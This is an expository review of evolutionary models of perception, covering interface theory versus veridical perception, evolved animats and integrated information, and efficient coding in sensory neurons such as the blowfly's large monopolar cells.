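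We can also learn little from the theorem about how selection groups causes, because both strategies have the same percepts and differ only in how they use them. Fitness-only even uses more of the information about the world, since it weighs every state that might have caused a percept, while Truth considers only one. A theorem about the best use of given percepts can't show which percepts will evolve, although Prakash and colleagues take the result as support for the interface theory.

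*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), a related paper that bears more directly on grouping, shows that a randomly chosen payoff function almost never preserves structures such as an order when there are many states. With six depths and six different payoffs, for instance, only 2 of the 720 possible arrangements rise or fall steadily. Real payoffs are not random, since neighbouring depths usually have similar payoffs. But many peak in the middle, because an animal can have too much water, salt or warmth as well as too little.

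### Perceivers with more than one use for what they see

The wading bird has one source of information and one use for it. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) argues that the case for the interface theory depends on this simplicity. Martínez first reproduces Hoffman's result with four categories and a payoff that peaks in the middle of the scale. The best order-preserving grouping yields a payoff of 0.48, and the best payoff-based grouping yields 0.67.

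Martínez then adds a second source of information in a model based on bark beetles, which judge trees by both smell and bark colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best odour concentration is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. One mechanism sorts the odour into four categories without information about the colour, and another combines the category with the colour to choose. Categories that follow the payoff for one kind of tree give a payoff of 0.40, those that try to follow both payoffs at once give 0.44, and those that preserve the order of the concentrations give 0.66. Order-preserving categories do best whenever the two payoff peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart, because an odour's payoff depends on the colour, and the most useful information the first mechanism can pass on without it is the odour's strength.

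The comparison somewhat favours the order-preserving beetle, which reverses its preferences when the bark colour changes, while the others seem to keep theirs. Also, its categories preserve the order of the stimuli but don't show what process in the tree produced the odour.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) varies the perceiver's goals instead. In each simulation, 1,000 agents sort eleven amounts of a resource into two categories, which evolve over 1,500 generations. An agent knows which payoff function applies to each choice and can act accordingly, but its categories stay fixed for life. About 99% of the groupings at the start don't preserve the order of the amounts. An order-preserving grouping became the most common in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more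 than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

Selection can favour order-preserving groupings even when an animal has only two goals. When Berke and colleagues simulated two payoff functions, these groupings won every time if the functions overlapped very little, and 91% of the time if they overlapped by about half. In all these simulations, payoffs vary smoothly along the scale. Berke and colleagues expect that selection would not favour order at all if neighbouring amounts had unrelated payoffs.

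### When the payoffs change from day to day

The wading bird shows why varied goals have this effect. Suppose it spends a third of its days fishing, a third looking for a place to sleep and a third looking for a place to bathe. Deep water keeps foxes away from a sleeping bird, so on sleeping days the six depths have payoffs of 0, 0, 4, 4, 8 and 8. Bathing is best in shallow water, so on bathing days the payoffs are 8, 8, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The bird knows what it needs each day, but its eyes always sort the depths into the same two categories.

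On a sleeping day, the middle depths and the rest both yield 4 on average, so a bird that tells only these two groups apart gets just 4. If it instead tells depths 1 to 3 from depths 4 to 6, the deep sites yield 6.67 on average and the shallow ones 1.33. It finds at least one deep site three times out of four, so it averages 5.33.

| Categories | Fishing | Sleeping | Bathing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
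| 3 and 4 / the rest | 5.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.44 |
| 1 to 3 / 4 to 6 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.89 |
| 1 and 2 / 3 to 6 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.11 |

The last pair of categories does better than every other pair except its mirror image, 1 to 4 against 5 and 6, which does equally well. Preferences can reverse from day to day under every grouping here, so the advantage of order does not come from an unfair comparison.

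The result does depend on two other assumptions. If the bird's eyes could regroup the depths each morning to match that day's payoffs, the bird would earn 5.33 every day. And if the bird couldn't tell what kind of day it was, it would have to go by each depth's average payoff, which is highest at 3 and 4. The payoff-based grouping would then win again, earning 4.44 against 4.22 for the best ordered grouping.

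Berke and colleagues defend the first assumption with visual illusions, which persist even when people know that they are illusions, but acknowledge that psychologists still dispute whether goals can alter perception. The second assumption matters for the debate about changing environments. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that Hoffman's model neglects environmental change, and that at least partly accurate perception does better once the model includes such change. In the bird's case, change has this effect only if the bird can tell what has changed. Prakash and colleagues reply that their theorem still holds when payoffs change, because both of their strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does not settle which categories would evolve.

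### Which differences are worth keeping

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result that covers both sides of the dispute. An animal has one fixed set of categories for all its tasks. For any two states of the world, $a$ and $b$, Dalla Riva defines

$$\sigma^2(a,b)=\text{the average over tasks of }\big(f(a)-f(b)\big)^2$$

where $f$ gives the payoff of each state in a task. If $\sigma^2$ is zero, the two states always pay the same and the animal can merge them at no cost. If it is greater than zero, merging them makes the animal's estimates of payoffs worse. With enough categories, the best groupings are those that merge only states that always pay the same.

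For a bird that only fishes, depths 1 and 6 give the same payoff, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the bird loses nothing by merging them. Once the bird also sleeps and bathes, $\sigma^2$ for that pair rises to (0 + 64 + 64)/3, or about 43. Depths 3 and 4 still give the same payoff whether the bird fishes, sleeps or bathes, so it never gains from telling them apart. Adding tasks therefore brings the categories closer to the structure of the world, but only as far as the tasks require. Varied tasks had a similar effect in Wentworth's theorem about limited memory.

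When there are too few categories, the best grouping gives priority to differences that affect frequent or important tasks, so a rare but deadly danger can outweigh something common but unimportant. This is close to the argument's conclusion about scarce internal resources. However, selection may follow this rule only loosely. In Dalla Riva's simulations, giving one set of tasks up to a hundred times the weight of another shifted the categories only slightly towards the more heavily weighted set. When two states differed very little in payoff, mutation often kept them in the same category.

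Grouping by payoff is therefore mostly what the claim about adaptation predicts, since a fishing bird that separates good depths from bad uses its single bit on the difference that affects its payoff. But the games count against a stronger version of the claim, in which each internal category corresponds to one cause. The bird puts pools made too shallow by drought in the same category as pools made too deep by flooding. No single process in the environment corresponds to that category, and the pools in it share only the property of being bad for the bird.

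A bird that leaves any bad pool loses nothing by treating drought and flood as the same category. If it did better to fly upstream in a drought and downstream in a flood, it would need to tell the two apart, and selection could favour separate categories for them. An animal's categories should therefore follow separate causes more closely when it uses the information in more ways. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, while a person may want a branch for firewood, a walking stick or a fishing rod.

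These models all treat perception as a rule that assigns a category to each state of the world. They can show when selection makes different causes trigger different internal states but, like the proofs about good control, they do not specify how the units carrying those states affect one another.

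## Simulated animals that evolve to catch falling blocks

Researchers can use a simulation to test whether selection for good behaviour also changes how units affect one another, because they know every unit and connection in each simulated animal and its ancestors. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved simulated animals, called animats, whose brains were very small networks, and counted the distinctions in those networks. They expected the count to rise as the animats adapted, and to rise most in tasks that needed the most memory.

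### The game

The animat lives at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall one at a time. At every step, the block moves one square down and one square sideways, without changing direction, and the animat can move one square left or right or stay still. Its task is to end up under blocks of some sizes and clear of others. Its fitness is the percentage of 128 trials it gets right, which cover every starting position, both directions and all the block sizes in the task.

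The animat is three squares wide, with a sensor at each end and none in the middle. A sensor is on whenever part of a block is above it, however high up, so only a block at least three squares wide can switch on both sensors at once. The network has eight on/off units: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. The hidden units can affect one another and the motors, but no connections lead into the sensors or out of the motors.

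There are four tasks. In Task 1 the animat has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. If both sensors are on, the block must be size 3, but the animat still needs some memory because it has to compare readings from at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2 it has to catch size 1 and avoid size 2, and it can't distinguish them with a single reading. Task 3 (catch 1 and 4, avoid 2 and 3) has more kinds of block but needs about as much memory as Task 2. In Task 4 (catch 3 and 6, avoid 4 and 5) the animat has to combine readings from at least three steps.

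### Mutation, selection and counting

Each animat inherits a genome, a string of 1,000 to 20,000 numbers between 0 and 255. The pair 42, 213 marks the start of a gene, and the numbers after it specify which units a logic gate reads, which units it sets, and what it does for each combination of inputs. First-generation animats have no genes and therefore no connections.

Every generation has 100 animats. An animat's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a score that grows by 2% with each correct trial, so ten more correct trials mean about 22% more offspring on average. The program copies the parents' genomes with random errors. Each number has a 0.5% chance of changing to a random value, and each genome has a 2% chance of losing a stretch of numbers and a 5% chance of gaining a duplicate of one. Albantakis and colleagues ran this process 50 times for each task, with 60,000 generations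 in each run. At the end of each run they traced one animat's ancestors back to the start, giving them 50 independent lines of descent per task.

They analysed an ancestor from every 512th generation of each line. They worked out how its network would move from every possible state to the next. For each state that occurred during the game, they tested all 15 possible sets of hidden units and counted a set as a distinction if it had an irreducible cause and effect anywhere in the network. They averaged the counts, giving more weight to states that occurred more often. They also identified the complex and calculated its integrated information, using an earlier version of the theory (IIT 3.0) whose formulas differ from the current ones.

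A hidden unit that only relays signals from a sensor to a motor adds to this count of distinctions, even in a network that has no complex. Under IIT, such a unit contributes nothing to a cause-effect structure, so Albantakis and colleagues also counted the distinctions within the complex.

### Fitness, distinctions and integration

The table gives the average fitness at the end of each task and the average rank correlations between fitness and three other quantities over the generations of a line. A rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

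| Task | Catch / avoid | Final fitness | Distinctions, whole network | Distinctions, complex only | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 3 | 94.2% | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 94.0% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1, 4 / 2, 3 | 82.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3, 6 / 4, 5 | 79.5% | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The correlations are highest in Task 4, which needs the most memory. Animats in Task 4 also evolved more distinctions and more integrated information than those in Task 1, although they performed less well. The gap in both measures widened when Albantakis and colleagues matched the tasks for fitness by taking only the seven best lines of Task 4. Comparing the best lines of one task with all the lines of another is slightly unfair, but the gap was already present when all the Task 4 lines were included.

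The correlations are much weaker for the complex than for the whole network, and a claim about IIT's distinctions depends on the complex. In Task 1, integrated information rose significantly with fitness in only 12 of the 50 lines, compared with 33 in Task 4.

Correlations within a line can also be misleading. Every line starts with unconnected units, which have no distinctions and play badly, so fitness and the number of distinctions both have to rise at first. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, avoided this problem in Task 4 by comparing only the last animats of the 50 lines, which share no ancestors. Fitness still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of distinctions in the whole network. Its correlation with integrated information was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their explanation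 is that the simulation does not penalise integration, so animats that play badly can have a lot of it too.

### Integrated and modular solutions

In Task 1, animals could reach a perfect score without integration. Thirteen lines did so, and in seven of them the final network was modular, with no complex and no integrated information. In a modular network, signals between units travel only one way, although a unit may feed back into itself. All seven evolved the same wiring, with two hidden units that each store their own last state. The other six had hidden units that affected each other.

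One of the seven lines developed a complex early on but had lost it by generation 13,824, and its fitness jumped at the same time. One of the integrated lines scored 87.5% for tens of thousands of generations with a single distinction and no complex, then developed a complex and soon reached 100%. For this task, selection therefore favoured neither integrated nor unintegrated networks.

Integration became more common as the tasks became harder. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 lines with perfect scores were integrated. In Task 4, no line finished with a perfect score, but all eight that scored above 90% were integrated, and the best modular network reached only 89.8%. If Task 4 had favoured neither kind of network, the chance of all eight being integrated would have been about 1 in 256. This estimate may exaggerate the evidence, because the fittest animats in Task 4 used more hidden units, and loops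 may arise by accident more easily among three units than between two. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a modular network with four hidden units might be able to solve Task 4, even though evolution did not find one.

They attribute the trend to the shortage of units. In an integrated network, units can together perform functions that they can't perform separately, so the network can do more without extra units. A simple timing problem shows how feedback saves units. Suppose an animat has to move on every third step without an external signal. Two hidden units, A and B, can keep time if A copies B's previous state and B switches on only after a step when both were off. If both are off at first, only B is on at the next step, then only A, then neither, and the cycle repeats.

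Without feedback between units, a network can't keep this rhythm indefinitely. Each unit can only follow the units before it and its own last state, so a repeating pattern either keeps its length or doubles as it passes through a unit. The network can therefore produce patterns of two, four or eight steps, but not three. With six hidden units, it could still get through a trial of 36 steps by counting them all and moving whenever the count was a multiple of three. Five on/off units would be too few because they have only 32 joint states, so an animat with four hidden units would need feedback.

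The same reasoning applies to the block game. Albantakis and colleagues say that a modular network could in principle do any task if it had enough units and time steps. The results therefore support the idea that scarcity makes selection favour integration, but only when the shortage is severe relative to what the task requires. Four hidden units were plenty for Task 1 and seem to have been barely enough for Task 4. Nobody knows how tight the limit is for a worm with 302 neurons or for an animal with billions.

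Integrated solutions were also more varied. Among all the animats that ever played Task 1 perfectly, those with integrated networks behaved in 332 different ways and those with modular networks in 44. Many mutations change how an integrated animat's network works without changing its score. Albantakis and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, since some members of a varied population may already be suited to new conditions. The variety could also explain part of the trend, because if there are many more integrated solutions than modular ones, random mutation will find them more often, even if they are no better.

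### The same blocks with poorer senses

Albantakis and colleagues repeated Task 1 with one sensor disabled. The blocks were the same, but the animats could no longer recognise a large block from a single reading and had to rely on memory. Their average fitness fell to 82.8%, yet they evolved more distinctions and more integrated information than animats that did the task with two sensors. Both measures were similar to those of the animats in Task 4. Four lines reached 98.4% fitness, three with a complex and one without.

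Disabling a motor had a similar effect on integration. These animats had to coordinate their movements over several steps, and they developed larger complexes with more integrated information, although their average fitness was only 78.8%.

The results were weaker in runs where each sensor had a 1% chance of showing the wrong state at any step. On average, these animats had no more distinctions or integration than those with reliable sensors. The 20 lines that coped best with the noise did have significantly more distinctions, but their complexes did not differ significantly.

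The runs with one sensor or one motor make it hard to claim that a network's organisation simply reflects its environment. Two animats can face identical blocks that move in identical ways, yet evolve different numbers of distinctions because one has poorer senses. The number of distinctions depends on how much the animat has to work out for itself, so it doesn't measure how many causal features the environment contains.

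### Mazes, new rules and other animats

*Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which animats evolved to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door. A sensor shows an animat whether the next door is to its right, but only while the animat is in a doorway, so it has to remember the signal on its way to the next wall. Across the final animats of 64 evolutionary lines, the rank correlation between fitness and integrated information was 0.94.

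This is far stronger than anything in the block game, but Edlund and colleagues measured integrated information differently. They calculated it from the activity they recorded in the maze, without setting the units to every possible state. The complexes they found usually consisted of sensors and motors, which can't belong to a complex in the block game, and only occasionally included the unit used for memory.

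Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new lines. The correlation across lines was 0.79. Within single lines it averaged 0.69 and varied widely. Animats with a given fitness always had at least a certain amount of integrated information, and this minimum rose with fitness. The study found no sign of a maximum, so an animat could have much more integration than its performance seemed to require. Such a minimum isn't universal, since seven lines played Task 1 of the block game perfectly with no integration.

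Joshi and colleagues also tested what happens when selection stops, by choosing parents at random after 45,000 generations. Within 1,000 generations, the best fitness had dropped from 91% to almost nothing, and the highest integrated information had dropped from 1.57 bits to 0.12. Mutation breaks up networks quickly unless selection preserves them. This is good evidence for the argument's claim that selection keeps useful connections, at least in a simulation where a network that stops working is not copied into the next generation.

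Integration may be more useful when the rules change. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015), Albantakis and Tononi took animats that had adapted perfectly to one block task, some integrated and some modular, and added blocks of new sizes. The rules for the new blocks agreed with the old task, were unrelated to it or reversed it. When the rules agreed, the integrated animats lost less fitness at first than the modular ones, recovered faster and were still fitter after 30,000 more generations. The short report gives no results for unrelated or reversed rules, so it doesn't show whether integration helps when previously evolved behaviour becomes harmful.

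Other animats can also make an environment more demanding. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* describes animats that evolved in groups of different sizes. Among those with the standard design, integrated information was highest in several conditions that included medium-sized groups. It was significantly lower when an animat's score did not depend on interacting with others.

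Evidence from networks that learn instead of evolving is weaker. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) trained simulated agents to drive round a track without touching the walls. Each agent had two, three or four internal on/off units and learned to predict its own observations. By a simple measure, agents that predicted better tended to have more information flowing between their units, and this relation was strong with four units. The relation was weak for the measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0. Good prediction had almost no correlation with staying off the walls, and some agents predicted very well while permanently stuck. Learning can therefore improve an agent's predictions and change its internal organisation without making it do better in its environment.

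### Do the distinctions correspond to anything outside?

The block experiments show that harder tasks produce more distinctions, but not that any distinction corresponds to a cause in the environment, such as a large block or a block moving left. Albantakis and colleagues counted the distinctions and measured their strength, and left interpreting them in detail to other work.

Albantakis and colleagues interpret one example from the best animat in Task 4. When this animat is following a block to the right, two of its hidden units together form a distinction whose effect is that the network stays in its present state and the right motor stays on. They suggest that this distinction means "keep going right", and they found a corresponding one for going left. Both meanings describe what the animat is doing. The distinctions probably correlate with the block's direction, but that direction is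 only part of what brings them about, since the animat follows some blocks and avoids others.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, measured the relation to the environment directly. They wanted to exclude cases like a camera, whose contents match the scene only because they copy what is on the sensor. So they asked how much the internal states add to what the sensors already show:

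$$R = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

Here $H(E \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the environment, in bits, for someone who knows the state of the sensors, and $H(E \mid S, M)$ is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the state of the hidden units and motors. Suppose that, given the sensor readings, a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a hidden unit is on when the block is moving right and off when it is moving left, knowing the unit's state removes that uncertainty, so $R$ is 1. For the camera, $R$ is 0 because its stored image adds no information to its sensor readings.

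Marstaller and colleagues evolved animats to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Each animat had four sensors, ten hidden units and two motors. In 200 lines the network was made of logic gates, like those in the later block experiments, and in another 200 it was an artificial neural network, which adds up weighted inputs. The environment $E$ consisted of four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor was on, which side of the animat the block was on, whether the block was large, and which way it was moving.

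$R$ rose over 10,000 generations in both kinds of network. At the end of evolution, its rank correlation with fitness was 0.55 across the lines of logic-gate networks. Across the neural networks it was −0.10, which is no evidence of a relation. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that this is because memories are harder to form in neural networks of this type. The neural networks still became quite good at the task (the best got 77 of 80 trials right), but the better ones did not represent more of these features than the others.

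They also examined each unit of a logic-gate network that had a perfect score. Even in this tiny network, some units carried information about several features, though others carried it mainly about one, and most features were spread over more than one unit. Networks of both kinds also had more information about the environment two steps earlier than about its present state, which makes sense because the animat must compare successive readings to do the task.

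Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, raises two objections to $R$. First, the experimenters choose the features, so $R$ can only detect information about features they thought to include. Second, a unit may carry information about a block without that information affecting what the animat does. In the terms used earlier, $R$ establishes correlation, which does not imply reliable triggering or representation. Albantakis also notes that the animats' $R$ reached only about 0.6 bits, so they needed little information about these features beyond what their sensors supplied.

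IIT's analysis avoids these objections because it covers only causes and effects inside the network, which also means it leaves out the blocks. The integrated network that Albantakis compares with a modular one has a complex of two units, which can form at most three distinctions. Albantakis thinks these could amount to little more than a contrast between one state of affairs and another, or between sameness and difference.

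To connect the two approaches, one would have to trace a block's effects through the sensors to a particular distinction, and then from that distinction to the motors. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) describes a method for part of this route, which traces the causes of an animat's movement back through earlier states of its network. In 2011, Edlund and colleagues planned a more general test of whether animats evolve "information matching", in which the structure inside an adapted complex fits the structure of its environment. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Albantakis and colleagues reported such a test in the experiments that followed.

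## A fly's visual neuron and the coding of frequent signals

Researchers who evolve simulated animals have to invent the environment. Those who study real animals can measure it, but they usually record from only a few of the cells that respond to it. Much of their evidence about tuning comes from tests of efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons use their limited responses to carry as much information as possible about natural stimuli.

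The psychologist Fred Attneave proposed the idea in 1954, and the physiologist Horace Barlow developed it. As *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) recounts, Barlow argued in 1959 that the retina removes redundancy from what the eye receives, so that a limited number of nerve fibres can carry as much new information as possible. In 1961 he extended the argument to sensory relays throughout the nervous system.

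A signal is redundant to the extent that other signals predict it. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if each point had its own nerve fibre, most fibres would repeat what their neighbours carried. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites early studies of television pictures that estimated the redundancy of natural images at well over 90%. A single neuron can also waste capacity if it produces some of its possible responses much more often than others. The best-known test of efficient coding concerns this uneven use of responses.

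### Contrasts in woodland and in a blowfly's eye

Behind the light-sensitive cells in a blowfly's compound eye are neurons called large monopolar cells. They respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings:

$$c = \frac{I - I_0}{I_0}$$

where $I$ is the brightness of the point and $I_0$ is the average brightness around it. Complete darkness has a contrast of −1. The cell responds with a graded change in voltage, and only a small number of voltage levels are distinguishable from one another. If the cell is too sensitive, many different contrasts drive it to its maximum response. If it is not sensitive enough, slightly different contrasts produce the same response and the upper levels go almost unused.

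Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, compared the cell's sensitivity with the contrasts that occur in nature. As Atick describes the study, Laughlin first scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation horizontally and recorded how often each contrast occurred. Laughlin then let the cell adapt to a steady light, suddenly brightened or dimmed the light, and averaged the cell's responses over repetitions of each change.

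The theory predicts that the response to a contrast $c$ should be

$$r(c) = r_{\max} \int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\, dc'$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest response and $P$ is the probability density of contrasts in natural scenes. The integral is the cumulative distribution, or the proportion of natural contrasts that are no higher than $c$. If 70% of contrasts are below a certain value, that value should produce 70% of the maximum response. The measured responses lay close to this curve. Laughlin had obtained its shape entirely from the scenery, so the agreement did not come from adjusting the curve to the cell.

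### Ten response levels for five contrasts

A simplified example shows why the cumulative distribution is the best curve. Suppose natural contrasts fall into five bands of equal width, from very dark to very bright, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. All contrasts within a band are equally likely, and the cell has ten response levels.

The best allocation gives the bands 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 levels, in proportion to their probabilities. The middle band has a probability of 0.4 and four levels, so each of its levels occurs 0.4/4 = 0.1 of the time. The same division gives 0.1 for every other level, so all ten responses are equally common.

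Without noise, the information the cell carries about contrast equals the entropy of its responses. Ten equally common responses have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten levels. If every band had two levels instead, the two middle levels would each occur 20% of the time and the four outermost levels only 5% of the time each, lowering the entropy to 3.12 bits. A good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense keeps the entropy of its outcomes low, but a sensory neuron needs varied responses, because a response that never changed would carry no information.

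Counting the levels from the darkest contrast upwards gives Laughlin's curve. The response reaches level 1 at the top of the first band, then levels 3, 7, 9 and 10 at the tops of the others. These levels are 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the maximum, matching the proportions of contrasts up to those points. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common, so small differences between common contrasts change the cell's response, while all very bright contrasts produce the same response.

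### From one neuron to a population

Many sensory neurons respond most strongly to one value of a stimulus, such as a particular pitch, and less to values on either side. A population of such neurons has a limited number of cells and spikes (the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal). Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, worked out how the population should allocate them. They start with evenly spaced neurons with identical tuning curves, then squeeze the curves together in some parts of the range and stretch them apart in others. Where neurons are more densely packed, each responds to a narrower range.

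If the aim is to carry as much information as possible, the density of neurons at a stimulus value $s$ should be

$$d(s) = N\,p(s)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $p(s)$ is the probability density of that value in the environment. Every neuron should have the same maximum firing rate. The smallest difference that the population can detect is then inversely proportional to $p(s)$, so if one value is four times as common as another, the detectable difference around it is a quarter of the size.

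If the aim is instead to minimise the average squared error in telling stimuli apart, large errors at rare values count heavily, and the density of neurons should be proportional to the square root of the probability. A value four times as common gets only twice as many neurons, and the detectable difference around it is about 30% smaller. The table applies both rules to 1,000 neurons and the five bands of contrast, as if each neuron had a preferred contrast.

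| Band | Probability | Response levels in one cell | Neurons for most information | Neurons for least squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 146 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 207 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 4 | 400 | 293 |
| Bright | 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 207 |
| Very bright | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 146 |

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, tested the information rule on five attributes: the pitch of sounds, how fast their loudness fluctuates, the orientation of edges, the fineness of visual detail and the speed of movement. They compared statistics from photographs and sound recordings with published data on neurons in cats and monkeys and on people's ability to detect small differences. The rule accounted for between 40% and 69% of the variation in tuning width in the four data sets that included widths. Curves with two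 more adjustable parameters fitted only slightly better. The squared-error rule fitted much worse.

The test for speed was weaker than the others. Natural speeds are hard to measure, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred their distribution from people's judgements and used it to predict the neurons' tuning. In all five cases the neurons and the judgements came from different species, and electrodes may pick up some kinds of neuron more readily than others.

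### Horizontal and vertical edges

Orientation is a good case to examine because researchers can measure it in photographs, neurons and human judgements. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than oblique ones in both natural and built surroundings. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* notes that this imbalance is already present in what infants see at three weeks.

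The visual cortex correspondingly has more neurons that prefer horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones, and these neurons tend to have narrower tuning. *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* describes this surplus in mice and reports that mice also distinguish horizontal and vertical stripes better than oblique ones.

Human judgements fit this pattern in two ways. Experimenters asked five people, two of them members of the research team, to compare the average tilt of two groups of small striped patches. The patches in a group either all had the same tilt or varied around an average. When both groups were uniform, people detected smaller differences near horizontal and vertical than at other angles. A varied group also looked up to 12 degrees closer to the nearest horizontal or vertical than a uniform group with the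 same average tilt.

The second effect suggests that people supplement uncertain evidence with an expectation that horizontal and vertical edges are common. The experimenters worked out which expectations would best explain each person's judgements. These expectations peaked at horizontal and vertical, and the peaks were about as high as those in photographs of natural scenes. Ganguli and Simoncelli point out that the brain may not need a separate record of how common each orientation is, because the spacing and width of its neurons' tuning curves could already provide that information.

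In *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of ten people as they viewed striped discs. Each person saw 1,200 discs and, after each one, turned a line to match its orientation. The researchers estimated how precisely orientation was represented, once from people's errors and once from activity in the visual cortex. Both estimates of precision were highest at horizontal and vertical.

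Then they surrounded the disc with stripes tilted 35 degrees from vertical. Precision rose for orientations close to that of the surround. This too fits the statistics of natural scenes, where the orientation at one place affects which orientations are likely next to it. The visual system's sensitivity therefore depends both on which orientations are common overall and on which are likely in the present context. The neural estimate is indirect, however, because a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across large groups of neurons.

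### Noise, energy and the choice of what to optimise

The simple rule for the fly's neuron assumes bright light, in which noise hardly matters. With more noise, some redundancy between signals helps to distinguish a real change in the scene from a random fluctuation. Atick shows how this changes the best code for the retina. In bright light, the retina's output cells should respond to the difference between a small area and its surroundings, which removes much of the predictable signal. In dim light, they should mainly add up the light over an area, which averages out the noise. Recordings from cats and monkeys show a change of this kind.

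Recent evidence on the retina is mixed. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) concludes that efficient coding predicts several of the retina's computations, but warns against equating it with removing correlations. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) examined four types of output cell in primates. One type went at most 13% of the way towards removing spatial correlations from natural scenes, and the other three did not significantly remove them. Noise could explain why removal is incomplete, but the study concludes that efficient coding may not fully explain how these cells respond.

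The best code also depends on energy use. Spikes use a large part of a neuron's energy, which is one argument for sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, explain that when strong responses use more energy than weak ones, the best code uses low firing rates more often instead of using all response levels equally.

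Koren and Panzeri add that information is useful only if it reaches other neurons. A neuron that receives spikes from others responds more strongly when the spikes arrive together. Correlated activity can therefore help pass on a signal even when it reduces the information in the population. In recordings from mice, such correlations were stronger when the animals judged a stimulus correctly than when they made mistakes. This result is hard to explain if the cortex only maximises the information it encodes.

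Maximising information can even mean ignoring part of the environment. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, imagine two neurons encoding two independent features of a stimulus. Before the neurons respond, the uncertainty about each feature (its standard deviation) is 10. One code reduces the first uncertainty to 1 and leaves the second at 10, while another reduces both to 5. The first code carries more information, because information increases as the product of the two uncertainties falls, and that product is 10 for the first code and 25 for the second. But an animal that has to avoid large errors about either feature would do better with the second code.

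### Fitting a theory after the fact

With so many possible aims and costs, a researcher could probably find some combination that makes almost any neuron look optimal. This is a real concern, because Park and Pillow reanalysed Laughlin's data and found that a different aim explains the response curve better than maximising information does. On their account, the cell minimises the average square root of the error in estimating contrast, so an error four times as large counts only twice as much.

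If a cell has many fine response levels and little noise, under this aim each contrast gets a share of the levels proportional to its probability to the power 2/3. The five bands would get about 13%, 21%, 33%, 21% and 13% of the levels, instead of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The practical difference is modest, and the most common contrasts still get the most levels. So the reanalysis undermines the claim that the fly's neuron maximises information, but not the more general claim that its sensitivity follows the frequency of contrasts.

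The new account needs testing on other cells, since a rule with an adjustable exponent can fit more curves than a fixed rule. Ganguli and Simoncelli's results are harder to dismiss as after-the-fact fitting, because they applied one rule to both sight and hearing and adjusted only the scale of each prediction. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) addresses the related problem that a theory may allow many equally good codes. It identifies conditions, including sufficiently different tuning curves, under which all the optimal codes contain the same neural responses. Recordings from single neurons can then contradict the theory.

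An experimenter can also change the statistics of the stimuli and see whether the neuron changes with them. Koren and Panzeri describe such an experiment on H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system. When the stimuli became more variable, its response curve became shallower and covered a wider range. When they became less variable, the curve became steeper and the neuron more sensitive within a narrower range. The coding changed after the statistics did, which a match between a neuron and photographs of woodland can't show.

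### Frequencies and causes

All these results concern how often stimuli occur. The contrasts that Laughlin measured came from leaves, branches, water, sky and shadows, but their distribution doesn't show which of these produced a given contrast. If a photograph of the woodland were cut into tiny pieces and shuffled, each point could keep its contrast value while every tree disappeared. The best response curve for a single cell would be the same for both pictures. Similarly, a tree trunk, a door frame and a hanging rope can all activate a neuron that prefers vertical edges.

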